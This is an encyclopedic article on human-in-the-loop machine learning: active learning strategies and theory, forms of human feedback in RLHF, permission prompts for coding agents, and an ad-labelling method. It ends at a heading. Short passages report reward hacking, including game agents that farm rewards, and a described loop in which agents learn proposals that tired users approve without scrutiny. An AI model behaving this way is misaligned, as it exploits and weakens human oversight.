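# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: active learning, machine teaching and learning from approvals

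## How human judgements enter a learning system

Human-in-the-loop machine learning covers methods in which people's labels, examples, corrections and approvals shape a computer system while it learns. Its uses range from spam filters to robots, chatbots and coding agents (programs that write and run software for a user). All machine learning involves people. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Fiebrink and Gillies, 2018) points out that they gather the data, tune the algorithm and decide what to model, though research tends to hide this work. In human-in-the-loop methods, people continue to give judgements while the system learns, so one answer can change what the system does next, and often which question people answer next.

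### Sorting messages into two folders

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, uses the example of sorting 2,000 posts from Usenet, an early internet discussion network, into baseball and hockey, with half the posts about each sport. Each post is an example, and the answer a person attaches to it, "baseball" or "hockey", is its label. Researchers call the person or system that supplies the labels the oracle, and early theorists assumed that the oracle was always right.

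Settles used logistic regression, a formula that turns a post into a probability, in this case the probability that the post is about hockey. In a typical version for text, every word has a weight, so "puck" raises the probability and "inning" lowers it. The program adds the weights of the words in a post and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A post that scores 0.97 then goes into the hockey folder and one that scores 0.08 goes into the baseball folder. The boundary is 0.5, and predictions near it are little better than guesses.

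A model is tested on posts it has not seen, because it could score perfectly on its training posts just by storing them. After training on 30 labelled posts drawn at random, Settles's model sorted 73% of unseen posts correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That 73% is a random baseline, the accuracy a model reaches when the examples for labelling are picked by chance. Another way of picking examples is an improvement only if it gives higher accuracy with the same number of labels.

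Some labels take no extra work, such as the spam flag that a user puts on junk mail anyway. Others need expert knowledge. Settles notes that marking the genes and diseases in biomedical articles often takes a biologist with a doctorate. Sometimes there is no right answer. Fiebrink and Gillies describe a project by Dumitrache and colleagues in which crowd workers labelled how terms in medical sentences relate to each other ("fever induces dizziness" is a case of "causes"). The workers disagreed about many sentences, and the researchers could not settle some of them either. The team weighted the labels by how far the workers agreed instead of forcing a single answer, and the resulting model was competitive with one that had learned from experts. A system can therefore learn from fallible labellers, provided that it does not treat every answer as certain.

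### Policies and rewards

Each action a robot or coding agent takes changes the situation in which it must choose again, whereas sorting one post has no effect on the next post. The rule the agent uses to choose its actions is called its policy, and is now often a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward.

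On-policy data is data produced by the current version of the policy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some training algorithms use only this kind of data. Human judgements therefore become less useful as the policy changes. A chatbot that has stopped making a certain mistake gains little from further complaints about it, and nobody has yet judged its new mistakes.

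Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Kaufmann and colleagues cite game-playing agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid a penalty. In both cases training worked as designed, but the reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

Finding a better reward is hard because nobody has a formula for a well-kept house or a helpful reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a behaviour, and uses its predictions as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences between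 outputs and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get higher scores. In early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, this procedure was most of what people meant by refining a language model after its basic training. By November 2026, Lambert was describing it as one component among several. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without human judgement.

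Reward hacking can still occur when the reward is learned. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate over whether agents trained this way will learn to exploit errors in people's judgement.

### The forms a judgement can take

A pairwise preference and a folder label look like different kinds of thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a way to put nearly all such signals on one footing: treat each as a choice that the person made from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose what they value more. In symbols, if $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, the probability that the person picks $c$ is

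$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 3$ the person picks the better one about 95% of the time, with $\beta = 1$ about 73%, and with $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss and carries no information at all. The system runs the formula backwards. Given what the person chose, it asks which reward functions would have made that choice likely. The inference therefore depends on what the system takes the alternatives to have been, and if it has them wrong, it can learn the wrong lesson from an honest answer.

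A person labels an example by choosing its category, so they must know what the categories mean and be able to recognise cases of each. The system learns which category the example belongs to but not why, and has to infer the reason (such as the presence of the word "puck") from many labelled examples.

In a comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks one. This asks very little of the person, since somebody who could write neither of two poems may still know which is better, but it also gives the system very little information. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, and both paths end at the goal, the robot can infer that it should avoid the rug, but not whether reaching the goal is good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that because comparisons provide so little information,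 reward models built from them are prone to give credit to the wrong feature. They still consider comparisons easier to supply and less inconsistent than ratings.

A demonstration demands the most of the person, who has to perform the task well. The system can then treat the performance as the best of all the paths the person might have taken. In the room with the rug, a single demonstration shows that the rug is bad, that dirtying it is bad and that the goal is good. The weakness is the assumption, explicit in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), that a demonstration is optimal by the person's own standards. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. People often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do, and a system that learns from demonstrations has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator.

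In a correction, a person supplies a better version of something the system did. The person must see the fault and know how to fix it, but need not do the whole task. The system learns that the new version is better than the old one, and learns where the fault was from the difference between them. It learns less about the parts the person did not change.

In small simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that the system learned most from demonstrations at the start, when it had almost no information about the reward, and that comparisons became the better choice later, for fine adjustments.

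Ratings, whether numbers or a thumbs up or down, require a steady scale, which people do not seem to have. This weakens the apparent advantage of ratings over comparisons. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to what they expected. On that reading, a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected", and an answer that pleased a user in January can disappoint the same user in June because the system has improved. It also matters whether anybody asked for the rating. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that volunteered ratings tend to mark very good or very bad replies, and that a system may then read silence as agreement.

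An approval is a yes or no to something that a system proposes or has done. To judge a proposed action, a person must foresee what it will do, which may take expertise if the action is a line of computer code. After the action, the person can look at the result, but any harm has already been done. The nearest case in Jeon and colleagues' scheme is the off switch, where turning a robot off shows that the person preferred stopping it to letting it continue. By the same reasoning, a yes shows only that the person preferred the action to no action. A person might approve either a clumsy repair or an elegant one if the alternative is leaving the program broken. A no provides even less information because, unlike a correction, it doesn't indicate what to do instead.

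### Who decides what gets judged

Someone or something has to choose the item that a person judges, whatever form the judgement takes. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify the field by who controls the learning process, and the two folders illustrate the difference.

In active learning, the program chooses the examples. It picks an unlabelled post by some rule (its query strategy) and asks a person which folder the post belongs in. In machine teaching, an expert on the subject, who may know nothing about algorithms, decides which posts would best convey the difference between the sports. Interactive machine learning lies between the two. The person drags a few posts into folders, sees how the program now sorts the rest, fixes what looks wrong and repeats, so the program's latest mistakes and the person's sense of what matters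 both influence the next example.

Who selects the items affects how useful the judgements are. Metz and colleagues note that the selection method is known when the system selects them. When a person volunteers judgements, their choice of items follows some pattern that is hidden from the system. That pattern is a clue to what the person cares about, but it can also mislead. A teacher who offers ten posts about goalkeepers, for example, provides a good deal of information about hockey but none about the doubtful cases.

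The boundaries between the three classes are not sharp. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024), which uses the same division, puts RLHF under interactive machine learning because human feedback shapes the model throughout. Yet in the standard procedure that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the program generates the behaviours and the questions, then waits for answers, which is close to active learning. It seems safer to classify each system by who picked the item than by the name of its method.

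*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) argues that in all these methods, including machine teaching, the AI controls the decisions and human input only guides it to a better solution. This is a fair description of who makes the decisions, but a teacher can still control the lessons. Someone teaching a program to file messages, for instance, can choose every training example and still have no say in where the program files the next message.

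### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" is used both for control through training and for control over a system's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to several traditions. In machine learning, the human supplies training data. In debates on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in aviation the human prevents harm. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that training is a loop, since feedback goes in and better behaviour comes out, but notes that its designers did not build it for oversight.

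*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "in the loop" for arrangements in which a person must approve every consequential action before it runs, and "on the loop" for those in which a person watches and steps in only when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a person on the loop still produces its decision, while a system that needs the person's consent stops.

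*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which coding agents help scientists run workflows, which are chains of computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Before it changes files elsewhere in the user's home directory or submits any workflow, it shows a permission prompt, a yes-or-no request to approve that one action.

When a scientist clicks "approve" on such a prompt, the click gives consent and the jobs start. If the operator also stores the proposal with the answer, the same click supplies training data. The stored pair has the same form as a post labelled "hockey", and from enough of these pairs a model can estimate the probability that this scientist will say yes next time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions earlier work on predicting a user's future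 choices, or reusing an old decision, to ask the user less often.

Teaching a program and giving it consent are hard to combine. A training set can absorb some wrong answers, as the medical sentences showed, but carelessly approving a command that deletes files does damage at once. The two jobs also require different questions. A program that asks in order to learn should often choose cases with a predicted probability near 0.5, where it is least sure of the answer, while one that asks for consent should choose the actions that could do the most harm, even when it is 99% sure that the user will agree.

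Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that could arise when a user's click both approves an agent's proposal and serves as training data. A tired user approves quickly. If training counts that approval as a success, the agent drifts towards proposals that are easy to approve without scrutiny, with confident summaries and plans that are simple to skim, and these make the next careless approval more likely. The human rater becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel", a form of reward hacking that exploits lapses in the person's attention. Their argument draws on research on fatigue, automation and people's liking for agreeable answers.

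## Settles's survey: letting the learner choose its questions

In active learning, the program chooses questions for a person to answer. Statisticians had long studied a similar problem, how to choose experiments when each one is expensive, and computer scientists had published methods for choosing questions since the late 1980s. Settles was the first to bring these methods together on a large scale, in a 2009 survey that grew out of a chapter of his doctoral thesis. He sorted them by where the candidate questions come from and by the rule for ranking those questions, called the query strategy. In January 2010 he revised the survey with additions and corrections from nearly a hundred reader emails.

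Researchers still use much of his vocabulary. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, describe most of the same strategies under the same names. They also counted papers on active learning in the main archive of language-processing research. The number peaked around 2009 and 2010, fell in the mid-2010s as neural networks took over the field, and has since recovered.

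### Invented questions, streams and pools

A learner can make up its own examples and ask for their labels, which theorists call membership queries. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with a neural network that was learning to read handwritten characters, using people as the oracle. Settles reports that many of the images the network generated contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of real characters. A search for the image with the most doubtful label tends to end halfway between two characters, say a 3 and a 5, and the image there is usually not a character at all, so the person has no correct label to give.

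King and colleagues had more success in 2004 with a "robot scientist" that studied the metabolism of yeast. Each example was a mutant strain of yeast and a mixture of nutrients, and the label was whether the strain thrived in the mixture. A program designed the experiments and a laboratory robot carried them out. These experiments cost a hundredth as much as randomly generated ones, and their materials cost a third as much as if the program had always run the cheapest experiment. The oracle was a physical test, which gives a result even for a combination no biologist would have thought to try.

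In stream-based learning, real examples arrive one at a time, and the program decides as each arrives whether to request a label or skip it. It can request one whenever the model's uncertainty exceeds a set level. A more principled rule uses the version space, which is the set of all models that fit every label so far. If two models in the version space predict different labels for the new example, the true label will rule out at least one of them, so the program requests it. If they all predict the same label, the labels already collected imply the answer. Finding the whole version space usually takes too much computation, so programs approximate it. Settles suggests stream-based learning for phones and other devices with little memory or processing power.

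Most applications use a pool, which is a large collection of unlabelled examples such as the baseball and hockey posts from Usenet. Developers label a few examples, and the program trains on those and scores the rest by its query strategy. A person labels the example with the best score, and the program adds it to the training set, retrains and repeats the process.

### Thirty chosen labels against thirty random ones

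Settles demonstrates active learning twice, both times with a pool and uncertainty sampling, which selects the example whose label the model is least sure of. One demonstration uses 400 artificial points on a plane, 200 from each of two round clouds with centres four units apart and a standard deviation of one unit. A model trained on 30 random points classified the remaining points with an accuracy of 0.7. With 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling, it reached 0.9 because the chosen points lay between the clouds, where the boundary belongs.

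The picture illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence. A straight line midway between two such clouds classifies about 98% of points correctly. Thirty random points should normally be enough to place a line close to it, so the 0.7 accuracy looks like the result of an unlucky draw.

The Usenet posts are a fairer test, since Settles averaged the results over ten divisions of the data. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling had an accuracy of 0.810, against 0.730 for the random baseline, and it stayed ahead throughout the first 100 labels. But this is a single data set with two equally common categories. Settles also cites cases in which active learning needed more labels than random choice, and acknowledges that publication bias may make active learning's record look better than it is. Later researchers compared the two approaches more widely.

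### Three measures of uncertainty

Suppose a third folder, for football, joins the other two. For each post $x$, the model gives every label $y$ a probability $P(y \mid x)$. Let $\hat{y}_1$ be the most probable label and $\hat{y}_2$ the next most probable. The least confidence rule uses only the top label and picks the post

$$x^*_{LC} = \arg\max_x \left[ 1 - P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) \right]$$

Margin sampling uses the gap between the top two labels and picks the post where it is smallest:

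$$x^*_{M} = \arg\min_x \left[ P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x) \right]$$

Entropy takes all the labels into account:

$$x^*_{H} = \arg\max_x \left[ -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log_2 P(y \mid x) \right]$$

Entropy comes from information theory and is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when the model is certain of a label, 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and 1.58 bits for three equally likely labels. If the model's probabilities are right, a post's entropy is the average amount of information a person supplies by labelling it, so it is a natural measure of how useful a question is.

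With only two labels, all three rules pick the post whose probability is nearest 0.5. With three labels they can disagree:

| Probabilities for baseball, hockey, football | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

Margin sampling picks the post in the upper row, where baseball and hockey are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy pick the one in the lower row, where football is still a real possibility. Settles leans towards margin sampling when the aim is to misfile as few posts as possible, since the label helps the model separate two folders it confuses. He considers entropy more suitable when the probabilities need to be accurate. Experiments comparing the measures gave mixed results.

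All three take little computation because they need only one prediction for each post in the pool. But they depend on a single model's probabilities, which can be far off when the model has seen only a handful of labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that uncertainty sampling may be unreliable at the start for this reason.

### Committees of models

A predicted probability of 0.5 can have two causes. The post may be ambiguous, for instance because it compares the salaries of baseball and hockey players, or the model may have been trained on too few labels to classify it. More labels help only in the second case, and a single model's probability doesn't distinguish between the two.

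Query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992, addresses this by training several models on the same labels in such a way that they represent competing hypotheses. The program then asks about the example on which the models disagree most. One measure of disagreement lets each of the $C$ models cast a vote. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for label $y$, the program picks the example with the highest vote entropy:

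$$x^*_{VE} = \arg\max_x \left[ -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C} \log_2 \frac{V(y)}{C} \right]$$

Votes ignore how sure each model is. Two models that put the probability of hockey at 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote just as evenly as two that put it at 0.95 and 0.05. McCallum and Nigam's measure, from 1998, keeps the probabilities. It takes the average $\bar{P}$ of the models' predictions and calculates how far each model's own prediction $P_c$ lies from it, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

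$$x^*_{KL} = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_y P_c(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{P_c(y \mid x)}{\bar{P}(y \mid x)}$$

Consider a post for which every member of the committee predicts hockey with probability 0.5. The average is 0.5, the entropy of the average is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. Whichever label the person gives, it will not favour one member over another. Now take a post for which half of the members predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The average is again 0.5 and its entropy is again 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling on the average could not tell the two posts apart. But each member now differs from the average by

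$$0.95 \log_2 \frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

Half of the committee is badly wrong about this post, and the label will show which half. The remaining 0.29 bits come from the uncertainty in each member's own prediction. For the pair at 0.51 and 0.49, the disagreement is only about 0.0003 bits.

A committee requires training several models instead of one, though Settles reports that two or three are often enough. Getting models that differ in the right way is harder. If they all make the same mistake on an example, their predictions match and the program never requests a label for it. For large neural networks, Zhang and colleagues describe a substitute that takes less computation, in which the program runs one network several times with a random part switched off each time and compares the predictions.

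### Estimating what a label would change

Some strategies calculate what a label would do to the model. Expected gradient length, which Settles and colleagues introduced, favours the example that would change the model most. The gradient is the list of adjustments that training would make to the model's weights, and its length measures the size of the change. Since nobody knows the label in advance, the program averages over the possible labels:

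$$x^*_{EGL} = \arg\max_x \sum_y P(y \mid x) \, \lVert \nabla \ell(x, y) \rVert$$

Here $\nabla \ell(x, y)$ is the gradient from example $x$ with label $y$. For a two-label logistic regression with predicted probability $p$, the expression equals $2p(1-p)\lVert x \rVert$, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents the post. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, just as in uncertainty sampling. The weakness is that a large $\lVert x \rVert$ can outweigh this factor. A post with $p = 0.5$ and length 1 scores 0.50, while one with $p = 0.9$ and length 3 scores 0.54, so the program would choose the second post although its label is already fairly certain. Settles acknowledges that badly scaled features can lead to poor choices, but has not found this to be a significant problem in practice. The calculation becomes slow when there are many features and many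 possible labels.

A large change to the model need not be an improvement. Expected error reduction, from Roy and McCallum in 2001, estimates the improvement directly. For each candidate and each label that it might receive, the program retrains the model and adds up the errors that the new model would be expected to make on the other examples $u$ in the pool:

$$x^*_{ER} = \arg\min_x \sum_y P(y \mid x) \sum_{u} \left[ 1 - P_{+(x,y)}(\hat{y}_1 \mid u) \right]$$

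The subscript $+(x,y)$ marks the model after retraining on the extra example. This strategy comes closest to what a developer wants, but it usually takes the most computation of any in the survey. With 30 of the 2,000 Usenet posts labelled, there are 1,970 candidates with two possible labels each, so the program has to retrain the model 3,940 times to choose one post to be labelled, and each retrained model then has to classify the pool. Researchers reduce the computation by scoring only a sample of the pool or by retraining approximately. The estimate also relies on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will underestimate its errors.

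Variance reduction avoids the retraining. It suits problems in which the output is a number, and Cohn and colleagues developed it for a robot arm, where the model had to predict the position of the hand from the angles of the joints. The average squared error of such a model has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the scatter in the true answers. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for a curve. Variance is the amount by which the prediction would change if the model had seen a different training set. Choosing examples well can only reduce the variance, so the program picks the example that leaves the smallest average variance $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ over all inputs:

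$$x^*_{VR} = \arg\min_x \langle \tilde{\sigma}^2 \rangle_{+x}$$

For some kinds of model, including neural networks, a formula approximates this figure. Zhang and Oles adapted the idea to classification with Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely a set of examples determines the model's weights. The program picks the candidate that minimises the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(I_U I_x^{-1})$, where $I_x$ is the matrix for the candidate, $I_U$ is the matrix for the whole pool, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. This reduces the uncertainty in the weights that matter for the pool. The method is slow because inverting the matrix for a model with $K$ weights takes on the order of $K^3$ steps for each candidate. A text model with a weight for each of 10,000 words would need about a trillion. Settles and Craven kept only the diagonal, which reduces the work to about $K$ steps, but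 the method remained much slower than uncertainty sampling. If the developers have picked the wrong kind of model, its predictions can also have a small variance and still be wrong.

### Outliers and near-duplicates

Uncertainty sampling tends to select outliers. If a pool of English posts contains a post in Finnish, the model has no useful weights for its words, so it gives the post a probability close to 0.5 and queries it first. The label then teaches the model something about Finnish posts, but there may be no others in the pool. Committees and expected gradient length have the same problem, because committee members can disagree about an outlier and its label can change the model a great deal. Expected error reduction and variance reduction largely avoid this problem because they measure the benefit over the whole pool.

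Density weighting adds the pool to a cheap strategy. Settles and Craven multiplied the score $\phi(x)$ from any base strategy by the average similarity of the example to the $U$ examples in the pool:

$$x^*_{ID} = \arg\max_x \; \phi(x) \left( \frac{1}{U} \sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{sim}(x, u) \right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts, and $\beta = 0$ is the same as the base strategy. Suppose the Finnish post has an entropy of 1 bit and an average similarity of 0.05, while an ordinary post has an entropy of 0.8 bits and an average similarity of 0.30. With $\beta = 1$ the scores are 0.05 and 0.24, so the program asks about the ordinary post. For 2,000 posts, the program has to compare about two million pairs, but it can do this once and store the results. Choosing a question then takes hardly longer than with the base strategy. Developers still have to find a sensible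 measure of similarity and a value for $\beta$. The weighting also lowers the scores of posts that are unusual but important, such as the first few examples of a new kind of spam.

Zhang and colleagues describe strategies that change over time. These first select examples typical of the pool, while the model's probabilities are still poor, and later select examples the model is uncertain about, when the boundary needs fine adjustment.

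Programs often request labels in batches, because retraining after each label is slow or because several people are labelling at once. The 20 most uncertain posts may well be replies in the same thread, where labelling one would have been enough to predict the rest. Settles found in the literature that taking the top of the list often does worse than drawing the batch at random. The usual remedy is to cluster similar posts and take uncertain ones from different clusters.

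### A cut-off on a line

The standard theoretical argument for active learning uses the task of locating an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. The examples are points spread evenly over that interval. Points above the cut-off have the label 1, those below it have the label 0, and the oracle makes no mistakes.

A learner given labels for random points can infer only that the cut-off lies between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. To narrow that gap, it needs labelled points close to the cut-off, and on average only one random point in 100 lands in a given stretch of length 0.01. The task therefore takes on the order of 100 labels. (The chance that 100 random points all miss the stretch is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 points.) In general, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels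 for random points.

An active learner can first ask about the point 0.5. If the label is 1, the cut-off lies in the lower half, and the upper half needs no further labels. The learner then asks about 0.25, and each answer again halves the interval that could contain the cut-off. After $k$ questions the interval has length $2^{-k}$, so seven labels are enough to locate the cut-off to within 0.01, since $2^{-7} = 1/128$. The number of questions grows as $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. For an accuracy of 0.0001, binary search needs about 14 labels, while random choice needs on the order of 10,000. A teacher who already knew the cut-off could convey it with two examples, one just on each side.

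A pool allows the same saving. The program draws 100 unlabelled points and sorts them, so their hidden labels form a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. Binary search finds the switch with about seven labels, and the position of the switch determines the remaining labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the cut-off as its canonical example of what active learning can gain.

Some richer problems allow a similar reduction in labels. Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that query by committee can reach an error of $\epsilon$ with on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, where $d$ measures the richness of the class of models. However, their proof assumes that the true model is drawn at random from a known distribution.

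### Problems that resist halving

Binary search works because some question always rules out half of the remaining cut-offs. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) showed that such a question may not exist when the boundary is a straight line in a plane. If $m$ points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from all the others. So even if a learner has asked about all the points but one and every answer was "negative", the last point could still be positive or negative. For some boundaries, then, the learner has to ask for every label and saves no labels by choosing its questions.

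How much it saves depends on where the boundary lies, as Dasgupta showed a year later in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. If the line cuts off a share $i$ of the circle, the learner needs on the order of $1/i$ random questions to find one point on each side. Binary search can then find both places where the line crosses the circle. The learner needs only a few random questions if the line runs through the middle, but on the order of 100 if it cuts off 1%. Rare categories raise the same difficulty in practice, because a program cannot search for the edge of a category until somebody has found a first case of it.

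If every way a line can divide the $m$ points on the circle is equally likely, the expected number of questions is on the order of $\log m$, much lower than in the worst case. Dasgupta also studied a greedy strategy that always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, it needs on average at most $4 \ln N$ times as many labels as the best possible strategy. For 100 points on a circle, $N$ is 9,902 and the factor is about 37, too large to be a useful guarantee for a pool that small. The theorem was still the first rigorous support, in a general setting, for this greedy rule, which underlies many query strategies.

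In 2015, Hanneke and Yang found the exact condition for an exponential saving in labels, for pools with error-free labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, explain it through the star number. This is the size of the largest set of points that meets the following condition for some classifier, called the centre. For each point in the set, another classifier disagrees with the centre about that point and no other in the set. For cut-offs on a line the star number is 2, with one point on each side of the cut-off. For straight lines in a plane it is infinite, since the circle can hold any number of such points. If the star number is finite, the number of labels grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If it is infinite, the number grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$ in the worst case.

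This result changes if the learner can invent its own questions. A line that cuts a single point off the circle also runs through the empty space around that point, and Wang and Dughmi note that a learner that can ask about that space can locate the line by something like binary search. The questions that help most in theory are therefore of the kind that Baum and Lang's labellers could not answer. Even invented questions do not help with intervals, where the label is 1 between two unknown ends and 0 everywhere else, because a short interval can lie anywhere on the line. The exact condition under which invented questions help is still unknown, though Wang and Dughmi offer a conjecture.

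### Wrong answers

Halving also depends on every label being correct. If the oracle mislabels the point 0.5, the learner permanently discards the half that contains the cut-off. A learner that allows for mistakes cannot reject a hypothesis on the basis of one answer. In *Agnostic Active Learning* (2006), Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford gave the first algorithm that works under arbitrary label noise. It keeps the logarithmic saving for cut-offs on a line, as long as the noise is small compared with the target error rate.

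Heavier noise removes the advantage of choosing which examples to label. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves this for decision stumps, which classify by a cut-off on a single feature. The goal is an error no more than $1 + \epsilon$ times that of the best stump. The proof treats the labels as tosses of a slightly biased coin, and finding which side the coin favours takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ tosses. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is on the order of 10,000 labels, compared with seven in the noiseless example, although accuracy is defined slightly differently there.

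According to a result in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of examples seen multiplied by the error rate of the best available classifier. If even the best classifier misfiles 5% of posts, a learner that goes through 10,000 posts may need about 500 labels, give or take a constant factor.

Noise also leads the learner to ask about the wrong examples. If a post is equally likely to get either label, its predicted probability stays near 0.5 however many similar posts people label, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing posts like it. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and proposes a classifier that may decline to classify such examples. With that option, its algorithm needs exponentially fewer labels than learning from random examples.

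In December 2025 Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class of models can gain something from active learning when the labels are noisy, which had been an open question for two decades. The main term in the number of labels needed is the one for random examples multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best classifier in the class, so the gain is about ten times as large when that classifier errs on 1% of examples as when it errs on 10%. For any given problem this gain is a fixed factor, which is far smaller than the exponential gain for the cut-off. The proof relies on an algorithm that Hanneke designed for the purpose, so it doesn't guarantee a gain from uncertainty sampling or other common strategies.

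### The tireless oracle

In his 2010 revision, Settles questioned the assumption in most of this research that the labeller is a single oracle who is always right and whose labels all cost the same. People get distracted and tired, and some examples are hard for people as well as for machines. Active learning probably makes these problems worse, since it sends the labeller one borderline case after another.

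One response is to buy several cheap labels for the same example and let the errors cancel out. The learner then has to decide whether to get its next label for a new example or for an old one whose label looks wrong. Sheng and colleagues assumed that all labellers are equally unreliable and showed that selective relabelling improves the data. Donmez and colleagues dropped that assumption, estimated how reliable each labeller was and sent later questions only to the better ones. They still assumed that each labeller's reliability stays constant. Settles left open what to do about labellers who improve with practice or decline with fatigue, and about examples that stay doubtful whoever labels them.

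Some labels also take longer to produce than others. Marking every speech sound in one minute of audio can take nearly seven hours. Settles and colleagues analysed how long real annotators spent on four data sets and found that the time could differ widely between examples and between people. Active learning that ignored these differences sometimes did no better than random choice, because it needed fewer labels but picked ones that took longer. To correct for this, a program can divide the value of each question by the time needed to answer it. On several language tasks, this did not reliably beat random choice even when the program was given the true times. Haertel and colleagues had more success with it in marking parts of speech.

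Other researchers looked for questions that were easier for people to answer. Raghavan and colleagues let a program ask about single words as well as whole documents, for instance whether "puck" helps to tell sports posts apart. People found words much easier to judge than documents, and mixing the two kinds of question worked very well. An answer about a word also gives the program part of the reason for a document's label.

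The best query strategy can depend on who is answering. In 2009, Baldridge and Palmer tested this with an expert and a novice annotating texts in a rare language. The expert's annotations were more useful for training when the program chose the passages it was least certain about, while the novice's were more useful when it chose passages at random.

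## Google's ad classifier and whether chosen labels save effort

Settles compared 30 chosen labels with 30 random ones. In August 2025, Google's advertising division made a much stronger claim, that a few hundred chosen labels did as well as or better than about 100,000 ordinary ones. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, write that the task was to find ads that break the company's content rules, such as clickbait. The rules change and new kinds of unsafe ad keep appearing, so in the worst case the company has to retrain its classifier on entirely new data. A small training set would make retraining much cheaper.

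### Pairs of ads on the boundary

A language model with no training on the task first labels each ad in a very large pool as clickbait or not, using a prompt that describes what counts as clickbait. The labels are rough, and the model misses many of the clickbait ads, which make up less than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic.

A program then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads the model labeled clickbait and those it labeled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given opposite labels to similar ads, so it probably can't distinguish the two classes well there. The program takes the closest pairs with opposite labels from these overlaps and sends them to experts. A pair might be two ads for the same mattress, one of which promises a secret that hotels keep from their guests. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, the program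 gives priority to those that cover more of the variety in the pool.

Like uncertainty sampling, Google's method looks for examples near the boundary, but it needs only the model's labels and a measure of similarity, not the model's probabilities. Working through many clusters spreads the questions along the boundary, which avoids the batches of near-duplicates that Settles warned about.

The program splits the experts' labels at random into two parts. It uses one part to measure how closely the model's labels match the experts', and the other to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small specialised data set. The program then repeats the process with the improved model. It stops when the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or when the model no longer improves.

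### Agreement beyond chance

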